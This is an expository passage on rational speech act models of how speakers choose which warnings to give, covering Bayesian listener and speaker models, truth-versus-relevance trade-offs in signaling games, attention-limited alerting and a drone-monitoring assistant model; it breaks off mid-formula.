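# Rational speech act models of how speakers choose which warnings to give

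## What is a rational speech act model?

A rational speech act (RSA) model is a probabilistic model of conversation in which speakers choose words by predicting how listeners will respond, and listeners interpret words by asking why a speaker would choose them. Linguists and cognitive scientists have built such models since 2012, mostly to explain how people take more from a sentence than its literal meaning, such as why "some" suggests "not all", or why nobody believes the figure when told that a coffee cost a million dollars. The same models apply to warnings. When a speaker knows of several dangers but can mention only one, listeners can learn something from which one the speaker chooses.

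Suppose a guide has time for one remark to a walker who is about to set off along a footpath. She knows of a wasps' nest beside the path, a rotten plank in a footbridge and a patch of nettles, and she must choose what to say. If she mentions the wasps, the walker learns that there is a nest, but he may also reason that, because she could make only one remark, the wasps are probably the worst thing ahead. Whether he is right depends on how guides choose their remarks. Explaining how he interprets the warning therefore requires explaining how she chose it, and an RSA model includes both.

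### Three layers of reasoning

This reasoning risks being circular. The guide chooses her remark by anticipating how the walker will take it. He interprets it by working out why she chose it, which depends on how she expected him to take it, and so on. In *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz stops the regress by assuming that people are not infinitely smart. Each person's model of the other is simpler than the real person, and the simplest model is of someone who does no strategic reasoning.

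In most RSA models that someone is the literal listener. He takes an utterance at its dictionary meaning, crosses out every state of the world in which it would be false, and keeps his relative confidence in whatever remains. Write P(s) for how probable he thought state s beforehand, and ⟦u⟧(s) for the truth value of utterance u in that state (1 if true, 0 if false). Then:

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)

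The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener scales up the surviving probabilities until they sum to one. Nobody claims that literal listeners exist, and Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, calls the literal listener a "dummy" component that brings the ordinary meanings of words into the calculation.

The speaker model sits one layer up. This speaker knows the true state and wants the literal listener to believe in it. She scores each thing she might say by how much probability he would then give to the truth, and subtracts what the utterance costs. Cost covers whatever makes an utterance burdensome apart from its meaning, usually its length or the trouble of finding the word (with warnings, the listener's limited attention will matter more). The score is the utterance's utility:

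U(u, s) = ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)

Because of the logarithm, an utterance with zero cost scores zero if it leaves the listener certain of the truth and below zero if it leaves any doubt. A false utterance makes the listener give the truth zero probability, so it scores minus infinity and this speaker never chooses it.

A perfectly rational speaker would pick the top-scoring utterance every time. Real speakers are hurried or distracted and sometimes say the second-best thing, so the models use a softer rule, called softmax, under which better utterances are merely more likely. The rationality parameter β sets how sharp the preference is. At zero the speaker chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. In between, each unit of utility by which one utterance beats another multiplies the odds in its favour by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when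 β is 3. In symbols:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(β · U(u, s))

Most papers write α where this one writes β. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, observe that most models use values between 0 and 20, and that modellers have no independent grounds for choosing one; they usually fit it to the data. Schwarz, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*, thinks this "looks terribly dodgy". The parameter multiplies the utility, so a speaker who cares ten times as much about the outcome behaves exactly like one who is ten times as reliable, and fitting β only makes sense if we already know how much the speaker cares. This is a nuisance in a study of coloured shapes but a more serious problem with warnings, because the listener wants to find out how much the speaker cares.

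The ∝ sign in the speaker rule also requires a list of utterances over which the speaker's probabilities sum to one, and the modeller has to supply that list. These utterances are called alternatives, meaning the other things the speaker could have said. Degen writes that RSA "simply is not a theory of alternatives", and Scontras and colleagues agree that the field has no settled practice for choosing them. They do allow a "null" utterance, meaning silence, where a speaker might reasonably prefer to say nothing. The guide could let the walker leave without saying anything, so silence belongs on her list.

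At the top is the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker model. For each state of the world he multiplies how probable it was beforehand by how likely the speaker would have been to say this, of all things, if that state were the true one:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) · P(s)

Modellers can add further layers of reasoning, but the evidence that people use them is mixed. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, cite several experiments in which participants' performance fell to chance when a game required deeper reasoning, and another in which about 15 percent of participants seemed to manage it.

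### Why "some" suggests "not all"

In Degen's worked example, Alex may have eaten any number of four cookies, from none to all. The listener initially gives each of the five possibilities a probability of 0.2. The speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all of the cookies. All three options have an utterance cost of zero, and β is 1.

Taken literally, "some" is true if Alex ate one, two, three or all four cookies. The literal listener who hears "some" therefore assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of these four possibilities. If the listener hears "all" instead, he assigns a probability of 1 to Alex having eaten four.

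If Alex ate everything, "some" and "all" are both true. The listener would give the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.25 after hearing "some", so the speaker is four times as likely to say "all", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the speaker's only true option, so she always says it. The pragmatic listener uses these probabilities to infer how many Alex ate. "Some" has weight 1 in each of those three states and 0.2 in the state where Alex ate everything, for a total of 3.2. After hearing "some", he therefore gives a probability of 0.2/3.2 = 0.0625 to Alex having eaten everything.

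| Cookies eaten | Literal listener, after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, after "some" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |

The probability that Alex ate all the cookies falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, purely because the speaker could have said "all" and did not. It stays above zero because a speaker with β = 1 sometimes makes the weaker statement even when the stronger one is true. With β = 2, it would fall to about 0.02.

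The result also depends on the listener's starting beliefs and on what else the speaker could have said. If everyone knows that Alex tends to finish the plate, and the listener starts at 0.8 on four cookies and 0.05 on each other number, hearing "some" lowers the probability of four only to about 0.71. With the original starting beliefs, if the speaker could also have said "some but not all" with no penalty for the longer phrase, the pragmatic listener who hears plain "some" ends at about 0.13 on four cookies instead of 0.06, because a speaker who meant "not all" had a clearer way to convey it. If the extra words carry a penalty of one unit of utility, the figure drops to 0.09. The listener's conclusion therefore depends partly on the penalties for utterances the speaker didn't choose. People do seem to reason this way. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment in which messages had prices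 in dollars, and the prices of the unused messages changed how participants interpreted the one they received.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, gave the first RSA account of "some" and tested it on fifty people. In one of their stories Laura's company gets letters that almost always have checks inside. Three arrive, and Laura reports by phone how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks. Participants then divided $100 among the possible totals. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, the difference disappeared, as the model predicts: a speaker who does not know whether "all" is true tells the listener nothing by avoiding it. (These results leave out trials in which the participant doubted that Laura's knowledge was what the story implied. With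 every trial put back, and an extra parameter for that doubt, model and average bets still correlated at 0.95 across this experiment and a companion one on number words.)

### From Grice's maxims to one utility

Rational speech act models build on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. In the 1970s he argued that talk is a kind of rational, cooperative action, and that listeners work out a speaker's meaning by assuming that she follows certain maxims. These fall into four categories: Quantity (give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more), Quality (try to say what is true), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). The maxims often conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker must either say less than the listener wants or say something for which she lacks evidence. Grice's maxims do not specify how much of one to give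 up for the other, and they make no numerical predictions to test in an experiment.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, compared the model's predictions with people's bets. They showed people three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group was told that a speaker had used a single word, such as "blue", and bet on which object she meant. A third group made the same bet after being told she had used a word they did not know, which measured how much each object stood out beforehand. If the objects are equally prominent and β is 1, the model gives "blue" a 0.6 probability of meaning the square and 0.4 of meaning the circle, since someone who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle". Across all the arrangements, the model's predictions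 correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 without the cases where the model predicts a bet of nothing or everything.

By 2016 Goodman and Frank could present RSA as a replacement for the whole set of maxims by a single utility. Scontras and colleagues show how the old categories reappear inside it. If the listener starts with no preference among the states, and n(u) is the number of states in which u is true, the speaker rule splits into three factors:

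S₁(u | s) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × (1/n(u))^β × e^(−β·C(u))

The leftmost factor is truth, or Quality. The middle one favours utterances that rule out more states, which is Quantity. The last favours low-cost utterances, which is part of Manner. (The paper prints the cost factor as 1/log C(u), but the algebra gives the exponential.) The approach still centres on balancing informativeness against cost, and *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) applies this balance to alerts in a time-critical task.

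Goodman and Frank use the word "rational" cautiously. Their theory is primarily about listeners, who interpret speech as if speakers were rational, an assumption Goodman and Frank call "perhaps optimistic". Most tests since 2012 have measured interpretation. Actual speakers work under time pressure and often say more than they need to, and a guide with a few seconds at a trailhead is more like them than like someone placing bets at leisure.

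### The cloud and the car

That formula has no factor for Relation, one of Grice's four categories, and without one the model fails for warnings. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) ask what to say to a friend who is about to step into a busy street while a car is coming and a cloud is passing overhead. If the friend has no idea about either, there are four possible states (cloud or no cloud, car or no car), and mentioning the cloud or the car eliminates two of them. Either remark leaves the friend with probability one half on the true state, so the two remarks have the same utility and the modelled speaker is as likely to mention the cloud as the car. Raising β does not help, because it only amplifies differences in utility, and here there are none.

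The guide is in the same position. If the walker thinks the nest, the plank and the nettles each have an even chance of being there, all three remarks score the same. The problem gets worse if he gives nettles only a one-in-ten chance. Learning of them then corrects his beliefs more than learning of the nest would, and with β at 1 the guide is five times as likely to mention the nettles as the wasps' nest. At β = 2, which the model treats as more rational, she is twenty-five times as likely. Surprise deserves some weight in a warning, since nobody needs to hear what they already expect. But the calculation leaves out how harmful each hazard is, even though nettles only sting a bit and the plank could drop the walker into a river.

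Sumers and colleagues used a simulated game to measure how much a listener loses when the speaker has the standard utility. Each object was worth the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and the speaker could tell the listener the value of one feature before the listener chose among three objects. The speaker with the standard utility picked true messages at random, regardless of which objects were available, and her listener earned 0.539 on average. When the speaker anticipated the listener's choice and was willing to exaggerate, the listener earned 1.28.

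Modellers usually deal with irrelevant information by naming a topic, or "question under discussion", and counting only information that bears on it. If the topic is the state of the road, information about the car counts and information about the cloud does not. This works well for conversation, and it would stop the guide from remarking on the weather. It does not help her choose among hazards, because the nest, the plank and the nettles all bear on what could hurt the walker. A modeller could narrow the topic to the worst hazard on the path, but that would mean ranking the hazards by hand instead of having the utility rank them. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) suggests defining an utterance's utility as how efficiently it brings the audience's interpretation into line with what the speaker meant to convey. That is still a measure of understanding, so a warning about nettles could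 score well even if it left the walker unaware of the rotten plank.

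## Which hazard is most worth mentioning?

A guide who wants the walker to come back unhurt has to consider what he will do after hearing her, not only what he will believe. Sumers and colleagues write of the friend in the street that "regardless of what they know, we want them to cross safely". Their change to the RSA model is small. The speaker still chooses by softmax and subtracts the cost of each message, but she scores a message by how well the listener can expect to fare after hearing it, instead of by how much probability he gives to the truth.

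To write this down, let a stand for something the walker might do, such as striding on or slowing down to look. A reward function R assigns a value to each action in each state of the world. After hearing utterance u, the walker takes action a with probability π(a | u), which depends on what he now believes. The utility of u is the average reward over everything he might do, minus the cost of the message:

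U(u, s) = Σₐ π(a | u) · R(a, s) − C(u)

The walker chooses his action based on his own beliefs, which may be wrong. The guide knows the true state s and judges his action by what it would lead to in s.

With hazards the rewards are negative. An action's reward is minus the probability that it ends in harm, multiplied by the loss, meaning how bad the harm is if it happens. Averaging over the walker's possible actions gives minus his overall probability of harm, multiplied by the loss. Softmax depends only on the differences between utilities, so the guide can set silence at zero and score every remark by how much better it is than saying nothing. Before she subtracts the cost of speaking, that score is the value of a warning:

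value = (probability of harm if unwarned − probability of harm if warned) × loss

This assumes that a warning affects only the hazard it names. If looking for wasps made the walker more likely to trip over a root, the guide would have to subtract that extra risk from the warning's value.

### The step, the wasps and the cliff

Suppose the guide is now at the start of a different path with three hazards. One of the stone steps is loose, there is a wasps' nest by a gate, and further on the path runs beside a cliff, in plain view. The numbers are fictional, and losses are in arbitrary units. A turned ankle counts as 2, a bad stinging as 10 and a fall from the cliff as 1,000. Making any remark subtracts 0.6 from the guide's utility, silence subtracts nothing, and β is 2.

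| Remark | Probability of harm, unwarned | Probability of harm, warned | Loss | Value of the warning | Value minus cost | Chance that the guide chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose step | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Wasps' nest | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Cliff | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

A warning about the wasps cuts the chance of a sting by 0.15, and 0.15 × 10 is 1.5. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.9. The softmax rule turns this into a weight of e^(2 × 0.9), about 6.05, compared with 1.49 for the step, 0.82 for the cliff and 1 for silence. Dividing each weight by their total gives the last column, which sums to 1.01 because of rounding.

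The guide is least likely to mention the cliff, even though it could cause the worst harm. She would rather say nothing, because the benefit of the warning is too small to justify giving it.

Other ways of ranking the hazards give different answers. The cliff comes first by severity alone, and the step comes first by probability alone. Expected loss, which is severity times probability, puts the wasps first at 2 and ties the step and the cliff at 1. The guide is still almost twice as likely to mention the step as the cliff, because she has no reason to count risk that her warning cannot remove, and a warning removes four fifths of the step's risk but only half of the cliff's.

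The drop in probability is how much the warning raises the chance that the walker takes care, multiplied by how much taking care lowers the risk. The cliff figures would arise if a careless walker had a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling, a careful one had none, and nine walkers in ten were already careful because they could see the edge. If a warning raises the share of careful walkers to 95 in a hundred, the chance of a fall goes from 0.001 to 0.0005. A warning is worth little if the listener was going to be careful anyway, if he will ignore it, or if being careful does not help.

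If fog hides the cliff, more walkers will be careless near it. Suppose the risk of a fall without a warning rises to 0.003, while the risk with a warning stays the same. The warning is now worth 2.5, and the guide mentions the cliff with probability 0.84 and the wasps with probability 0.11. The fall is as bad as before, so how often she mentions a hazard is a poor measure of how bad it is. This makes it hard for a listener to infer the losses from her warnings.

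The cliff example also shows a limit of the literal listener, who learns only by ruling out states. The walker can already see the cliff, so "there's a cliff" rules out nothing, and in a strict RSA model his behaviour would not change. Real reminders do change behaviour, by bringing a known danger to mind at the right moment. The formula for the value of a warning can accommodate this, since it needs only the two probabilities of harm, but those probabilities have to come from outside the model.

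### Three speakers in one game

The older experiments could not show whether speakers want listeners to know the truth or to choose well. In a game like the one with the blue square and the blue circle, only one choice is right, so speakers with either aim will say the same things. Sumers and colleagues confirmed this in their first simulation. When they gave one object a large reward and the others none, speakers with three different aims behaved identically.

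The aims can favour different statements in signaling bandits, Sumers and colleagues' game of colours and shapes. The game combines a signaling game, in which one player knows something and sends a message that another player acts on, with a multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses among options with different rewards. Sumers and colleagues set green at 2, red at 0 and blue at −2, with circles at 1 and the other two shapes at 0 and −1, so the nine possible objects are worth between −3 and 3 points. The listener knows none of these values. The speaker describes one feature and may give a false value for it.

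The belief speaker is the standard RSA speaker. The action speaker decides in advance which object is best, and her utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener picks it. The combined speaker uses the average reward over everything the listener might pick, which is the utility at the start of this section without the cost. In the street example, according to Sumers and colleagues, an action speaker might say "Cross after that car passes!" and a combined speaker might say "Look both ways!", which leaves the decision to the friend and covers cars that the speaker cannot see.

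The guide who calculates the value of a warning is a combined speaker. Its difference from the action speaker matters for warnings because preventing the worst outcome is not the same as bringing about the best one. In one set of three objects, a red circle was the best choice and a blue square was one to avoid. With the action speaker, the listener took the red circle with probability 0.737 and earned an average reward of 0.456. The combined speaker did more to keep him away from the blue square. He took the red circle less often, with probability 0.627, but his average reward rose to 0.482.

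In their second simulation, Sumers and colleagues ran all three speakers on each of the 84 possible sets of three objects. They also measured how well the listener would do using the same message in all the other sets.

| Speaker | Proportion of messages that are true | Chance that the listener picks the best object | Reward in the present set | Reward across all sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
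| Belief | 1.00 | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 0.33 | 0.772 | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.742 | 1.28 | 0.522 |

The action and combined speakers lie roughly two-thirds of the time to earn the higher reward in the present set. Across all sets, their listeners do slightly worse than if the speakers had picked true facts at random.

### Why a speaker who wants good outcomes exaggerates

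None of these speakers gains anything from deceiving the listener. The combined speaker exaggerates because it helps him choose.

Suppose the three objects are a red circle worth 1, a red object of neutral shape worth 0 and a blue object of neutral shape worth −2. The listener thinks every feature is equally likely to be good or bad, so with no message he picks at random and averages −0.33. If the speaker truthfully says that circles are worth 1, he expects one point from the red circle and nothing from the others. He is also a softmax chooser, and with the reliability that Sumers and colleagues gave him, he takes the circle with probability 0.91 and averages 0.82. If she says that circles are worth 2, he expects more from the circle, so he takes it with probability 0.995 and averages 0.99. The lie raises his average reward by 0.17 points, so a speaker who cares only about his points will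 prefer it.

Exaggeration here makes up for a listener who does not always act on what he believes. A guide might likewise tell a walker who looks half asleep that the wasps' nest is enormous. A false statement can also make up for something the speaker has no room to say. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, describe a version of the game with mushrooms, where red is worth nothing and blue is worth −2. The claim that red is worth 1 is false, but it leads a forager away from a bad blue mushroom, which is useful if the speaker can say nothing else.

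The exaggerated message can hurt the listener in a later choice. Suppose the listener who heard about circles next meets a blue circle worth −1, a red object of neutral shape worth 0 and a green one worth 2. The honest message would also mislead him here, because circles are good but this one is blue. The exaggerated message misleads him more. He averages −0.82 after the honest message and −0.99 after the exaggerated one, and this difference exactly cancels his earlier gain.

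In the third simulation, the speakers chose messages for a listener choosing among all nine objects rather than three, and Sumers and colleagues then tested those messages on the sets of three. The share of the combined speaker's messages that were true rose from 36 to 53 percent, and the listener's reward across sets rose from 0.522 to 0.949. The action speaker improved less, to 44 percent true and a reward of 0.748. It focused on getting the listener to choose the best object, the green circle, and would overstate the value of circles to do so, which didn't help the listener in sets without a green circle. The combined speaker more often told the truth about the features with the most extreme values, such as green being worth 2 or blue being worth −2.

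Some of the remaining falsehoods occur because the softmax sometimes picks a message with lower utility. Sumers and colleagues also worked out the limit of infinite β, where each speaker always chooses a message of the highest utility. The combined speaker still tells the truth less than half the time when only three objects are in view. When all nine are in view, she always tells the truth, saying that green is worth 2, and the listener averages 1.28 across sets, compared with 0.539 with the belief speaker. Her utility doesn't reward honesty, but she becomes honest because a lie that helps with one choice would hurt with too many others.

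That gives the guide much more reason to avoid exaggerating to someone who will walk many paths than to a visitor who is going home tomorrow.

### People prefer the truth

People do not seem to need that reason. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to advise tourists picking mushrooms. When participants chose to describe a feature, such as spots, they almost always gave its true value. The outcome-driven model predicted that they would often say spots were worth 2 when the true figure was 1. The model already allowed for the later choices that some of the tourists would face, so looking beyond the immediate choice cannot account for the difference.

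This is a serious objection to treating speakers as pure maximisers of the listener's outcome. It might have an innocent explanation, since the participants never saw what the tourists did with their advice and may not have realised that exaggeration would help. The reply that Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, offered was to accept that people value truth for itself and to add it to the utility. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a software version of their model, gives the formula as:

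U(u) = λ · U_relevance(u) + (1 − λ) · U_truth(u) − C(u)

Relevance is the listener's average reward, as before. Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The weight λ runs from 0, where the speaker cares only about truth, to 1, where she cares only about the listener's reward.

Two experiments estimated the weight, again with mushrooms. In the first, participants chose freely from 30 messages, each pairing one of six features with one of five values. In the second, they saw three mushrooms and a single message, and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. The researchers picked many of these messages so that truth and usefulness conflicted. Some were false but helpful, like the claim about red, and others were true but harmful. For example, spots are worth 1, but saying so may lead the tourist to a spotted blue mushroom worth −1. In both experiments, the instructions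 stressed truth for some participants, relevance for others, and neither for the rest. When Liu and colleagues later gave the task to language models, their truth instruction was "Always, and only, say true facts", and their relevance instruction told the speaker that she was allowed to lie.

| Instructions | Fitted λ, free choice | Fitted λ, say it or stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress on truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
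| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Stress on relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In both experiments, people given neutral instructions fell between the extremes. When truth and usefulness conflicted, they became gradually more willing to say something false as it became more helpful, rather than switching at a fixed point. The weights also bear on the innocent explanation, because participants moved a long way towards useful falsehoods when the instructions stressed relevance. They could evidently work out which falsehoods were useful, but held back when the instructions were neutral.

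A weight of 0.55 on usefulness can still favor truth, depending on the units. Swapping a true message for a false one lowers the speaker's utility by 2 × (1 − λ), and each extra point for the listener raises it by λ. At 0.55, a lie has to gain the listener an extra 1.6 points before the speaker should prefer it. The threshold is 3.7 points when truth is stressed and 0.35 when relevance is stressed. Saying that circles were worth 2 gained the listener 0.17 points, so even people told to put relevance first should usually have given the true value. This fits the 2022 result well. Most exaggerations in the game help only a little, so a moderate dislike of lying is enough to rule them out.

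The neutral weights from the two experiments, 0.55 and 0.75, are too far apart to treat λ as a fixed trait of speakers. Liu and colleagues observe that a speaker in the free-choice task can be both honest and helpful on every trial. Participants therefore had little need to show how they would handle a real conflict between the two, which is one likely cause of the difference. In the slider task, their only options were the message in front of them and silence.

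The experiments count against the claim that speakers care only about the listener's reward. Linglib goes further and treats any λ below 1 as evidence against relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's view that speakers aim at relevance and not separately at truthfulness. That conclusion is too strong, because relevance theorists measure relevance by what an utterance adds to the listener's thinking, weighed against the effort of processing it. The points the listener earns from mushrooms are at best a proxy for that.

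### From mushrooms to warnings

The truth score is the same for every true statement, however obvious or trivial. "There are nettles" gets the same truth score as "there is a wasps' nest", so only the relevance part of the formula distinguishes them. If silence scores zero for truth, being neither true nor false, the formula also gives the guide a small reward for making any true remark. With λ at 0.55, this bonus is 0.45. Adding it to the scores for the step, wasps and cliff warnings would leave their order unchanged but make the guide less likely to say nothing.

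The cost term is also relevant to warnings. In the free-choice experiment, participants favored positive messages more than the basic model predicted, and Linglib includes an optional extra cost for negative messages to capture this. Warnings are nearly always negative messages. If the bias carries over, a guide who could protect the walker equally well by praising the upper path or by mentioning the wasps on the lower one would tend to praise the upper path, and the walker would never learn about the nest.

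A speaker can also exaggerate without saying anything false. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* models speakers who want the listener to reach a particular conclusion, whether or not it is true. Their utility is the usual reward for making him believe the truth plus a weighted reward for making him believe that conclusion. A plainly false statement still scores minus infinity, so the speaker can mislead only by choosing which true things to say. If the guide's brother runs a boat to the same village, for example, she could describe every nettle on the path and leave out the new handrail, and the walker would overestimate the danger.

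Outright exaggeration is also common when speaker and listener want different things. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) reports a test of whether this is an artefact of making people answer with a number, which is easy to inflate. Money was at stake, and some participants could write freely. Those participants still exaggerated, and they still revealed more information than game theory predicts for people with opposed interests.

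The size of the losses is the greatest difficulty in applying the fitted weights to real hazards. Truth contributes at most 2 × (1 − λ) to a choice between an honest message and a false one, whereas the contribution of relevance grows with the stakes. If calling the wasps' nest enormous would cut the chance of a stinging from 0.05 to 0.02, the exaggeration gains 0.3 in relevance. This is far below the 1.6 needed to favor a lie when λ is 0.55, so the guide describes the nest accurately. With a rotten bridge over a gorge, the loss from a fall might be 1,000. If an honest warning leaves a 0.01 chance of a fall and exaggerating would halve it, the lie gains 5 in relevance, and the same guide with the same λ will usually tell it.

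Perhaps people do behave like this. Many would tell a child that a bridge is certain to collapse if that kept the child off it. But people may instead hold themselves to a stricter standard of truth when the danger is serious, because the listener may have to rely on their next warning too. The experiments cannot settle this because the best and worst mushrooms are only six points apart, and the instructions in Liu and colleagues' version of the task say that none of them is poisonous.

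## How does limited attention change which warnings are given?

When the guide chose between the loose step, the wasps and the cliff, each remark had a cost of 0.6. That figure covered her effort in speaking, the interruption to the walker, who has to stop and listen, and the lost chance to mention the cliff while she talks about the wasps. Many models combine these in a single cost term, C(u). But these costs fall on different people and depend on different things, and a speaker who is short of time will not always give the same warnings as one who merely dislikes talking.

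### Effort and interruption

RSA modellers, including Scontras and colleagues, usually focus on the speaker's effort, as does *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026). This makes sense when a speaker is picking out a blue square, but effort matters much less for warnings, because few guides would let someone walk onto a rotten bridge to avoid saying a sentence.

The listener's time can be far more valuable. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a program that takes this into account when deciding whether to interrupt a computer user about new email. How much an interruption disrupts the user depends on what he is doing, which the program estimates from clues such as his calendar, the noise in his office and his recent typing. It then averages the disruption over the possible activities, weighting each by its probability. The benefit of an alert is that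 he reads the message sooner, so the program calculates it by multiplying the harm done by each hour of delay by the hours saved. The program sends an alert if the benefit exceeds the expected disruption.

Suppose the user loses 3 units of utility for each hour a message is delayed, and he will next check his inbox in forty minutes. An immediate alert saves him 2 units. Suppose also that he loses 1 unit if interrupted while browsing and 6 if interrupted while giving a presentation. If there is a 90 percent chance that he is browsing, the expected loss from interrupting him is 1.5, so the alert is worth sending. At even odds the expected loss is 3.5, so the message can wait, even though the information is still useful to him. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) draws the same distinction between the value of a piece of information and the value of an alert about it.

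Horvitz and colleagues also let the cost of an interruption depend on how many messages share it. In the guide's case, most of the 0.6 may come from stopping the walker. The cliff warning, worth 0.5, did not justify stopping him on its own. But if a second remark adds only 0.2 once he has stopped, she should mention the cliff after warning him about the wasps. This calculation treats the two warnings as independent. Horvitz and colleagues point out that this assumption can overstate the value of a bundle of emails, since messages that arrive together often concern the same thing.

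### A price per warning or a limited total

The remaining drawback of giving a warning is that it can leave no room for another. A fixed penalty per message represents this badly. Suppose the guide may now make several remarks and always picks the best combination. In one version, each remark carries a penalty of 0.6 and she can make as many as she likes. In the other, remarks carry no penalty, but the walker will listen to only two.

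| Path | Value of each warning | Warnings at a price of 0.6 each | Warnings with a limit of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day | Wasps 1.5, step 0.8, cliff 0.5 | Wasps, step | Wasps, step |
| Fog | Cliff 2.5, wasps 1.5, step 0.8 | Cliff, wasps, step | Cliff, wasps |
| Clear day, cliff only | Cliff 0.5 | None | Cliff |

When fog makes the cliff warning more valuable, a guide who is penalized for each warning adds it to the ones she already gives. A guide who can use only a limited amount of the walker's attention has to drop another warning to make room, so she stops mentioning the step, though it is as dangerous as before. If the only hazard on the path is a plainly visible cliff, this second guide mentions it because she has no better use for the walker's attention.

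No single penalty per remark could reproduce her choices. The penalty would have to be below 0.8 to keep the step on her list on the clear day, and above 0.8 to remove it in the fog. Making a remark means giving up the value of whatever it displaces, and that value changes from path to path.

The stakes also affect the two versions differently. If every loss were ten times as great, a guide with a penalty of 0.6 per remark would mention all three hazards even on the clear day, because the penalty would be trivial next to the harm she could prevent. A guide limited to two remarks would still mention only the wasps and the step. A walker therefore needs some idea of which constraint the guide is under to judge the danger from her warnings.

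If the limit is on time instead of the number of remarks, wording matters too. Suppose the guide has twenty seconds in the fog. Explaining the way round the cliff takes fifteen, explaining where the wasps are takes ten, and mentioning the step takes five. Her best choice is to mention the cliff and the step, for a total value of 3.3. But if the walker knows the path and will understand "wasps at the gate" without directions, that warning takes only five seconds. She can then mention the cliff and the wasps, for a total value of 4.0.

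Even when there is time to give every warning, people may pay less attention to each one as the number grows. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, whose computers showed them reminders about vaccines, tests and other recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians' likelihood of accepting any given reminder fell by 30 percent.

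If the walker behaved like that, the guide would have a reason to leave out some warnings even if talking took no effort. The wasp warning alone is worth 1.5. Adding the step raises the total to 2.3, but each warning has only 70 percent of its effect, which leaves 1.61. Adding the cliff raises the total to 2.8 but cuts each warning's effect to 49 percent, which leaves 1.37. She would do better to mention only the wasps than everything.

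The 30 percent figure comes from comparing clinicians with each other, so giving the same clinician fewer reminders may not have the same effect. Clinicians who see more complicated patients get more reminders, and although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for this, other differences could remain. They also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of the reminders, which simple overload would not predict. However, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over the months, which it should have if clinicians were just getting bored with them. This fits the idea that warnings compete with others shown at the same time.

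*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts in hospitals and counted 30 with negative effects and 14 with positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. But *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* found no significant change in prescribing after researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month. The removed alerts may already have been using little attention, since 55 percent of the physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread.

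### Planning a sequence of alerts

*Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) adds crowding out to an RSA model. The speaker is a computer assistant that helps a human operator monitor four drones. Each drone has six properties, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed, so the operator has 24 properties to follow. A property becomes critical when its value enters a preset danger range, such as a battery level of 15 percent or less.

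The assistant plans its messages over seven time steps. An alert that names both the drone and the problem takes three steps. One that names only the problem, such as "battery", takes two, and a beep takes one. The assistant can also stay silent. The planner's score includes no separate penalty for long messages. Their only disadvantage is that they take up steps in which the assistant could have said something else.

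To predict what an alert will do, the model begins with the operator's interpretation. He uses Bayes' rule to work out which property the alert refers to, and his existing expectations serve as the starting probabilities. If he already expects drone 1's battery to fail, "battery" will probably send him to the right reading. (In his model of the speaker, the assistant picks at random among the messages that fit the problem. The recursion therefore starts from a literal speaker, where the models described so far start from a literal listener.)

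The interpretation determines how much attention, from 0 to 1, the operator gives each property. Attention in turn determines how far his belief moves towards the truth. If a is his attention to a property and b(v) is the probability he gave to value v beforehand, his new belief is:

b′(v) = a · [v is the true value] + (1 − a) · b(v)

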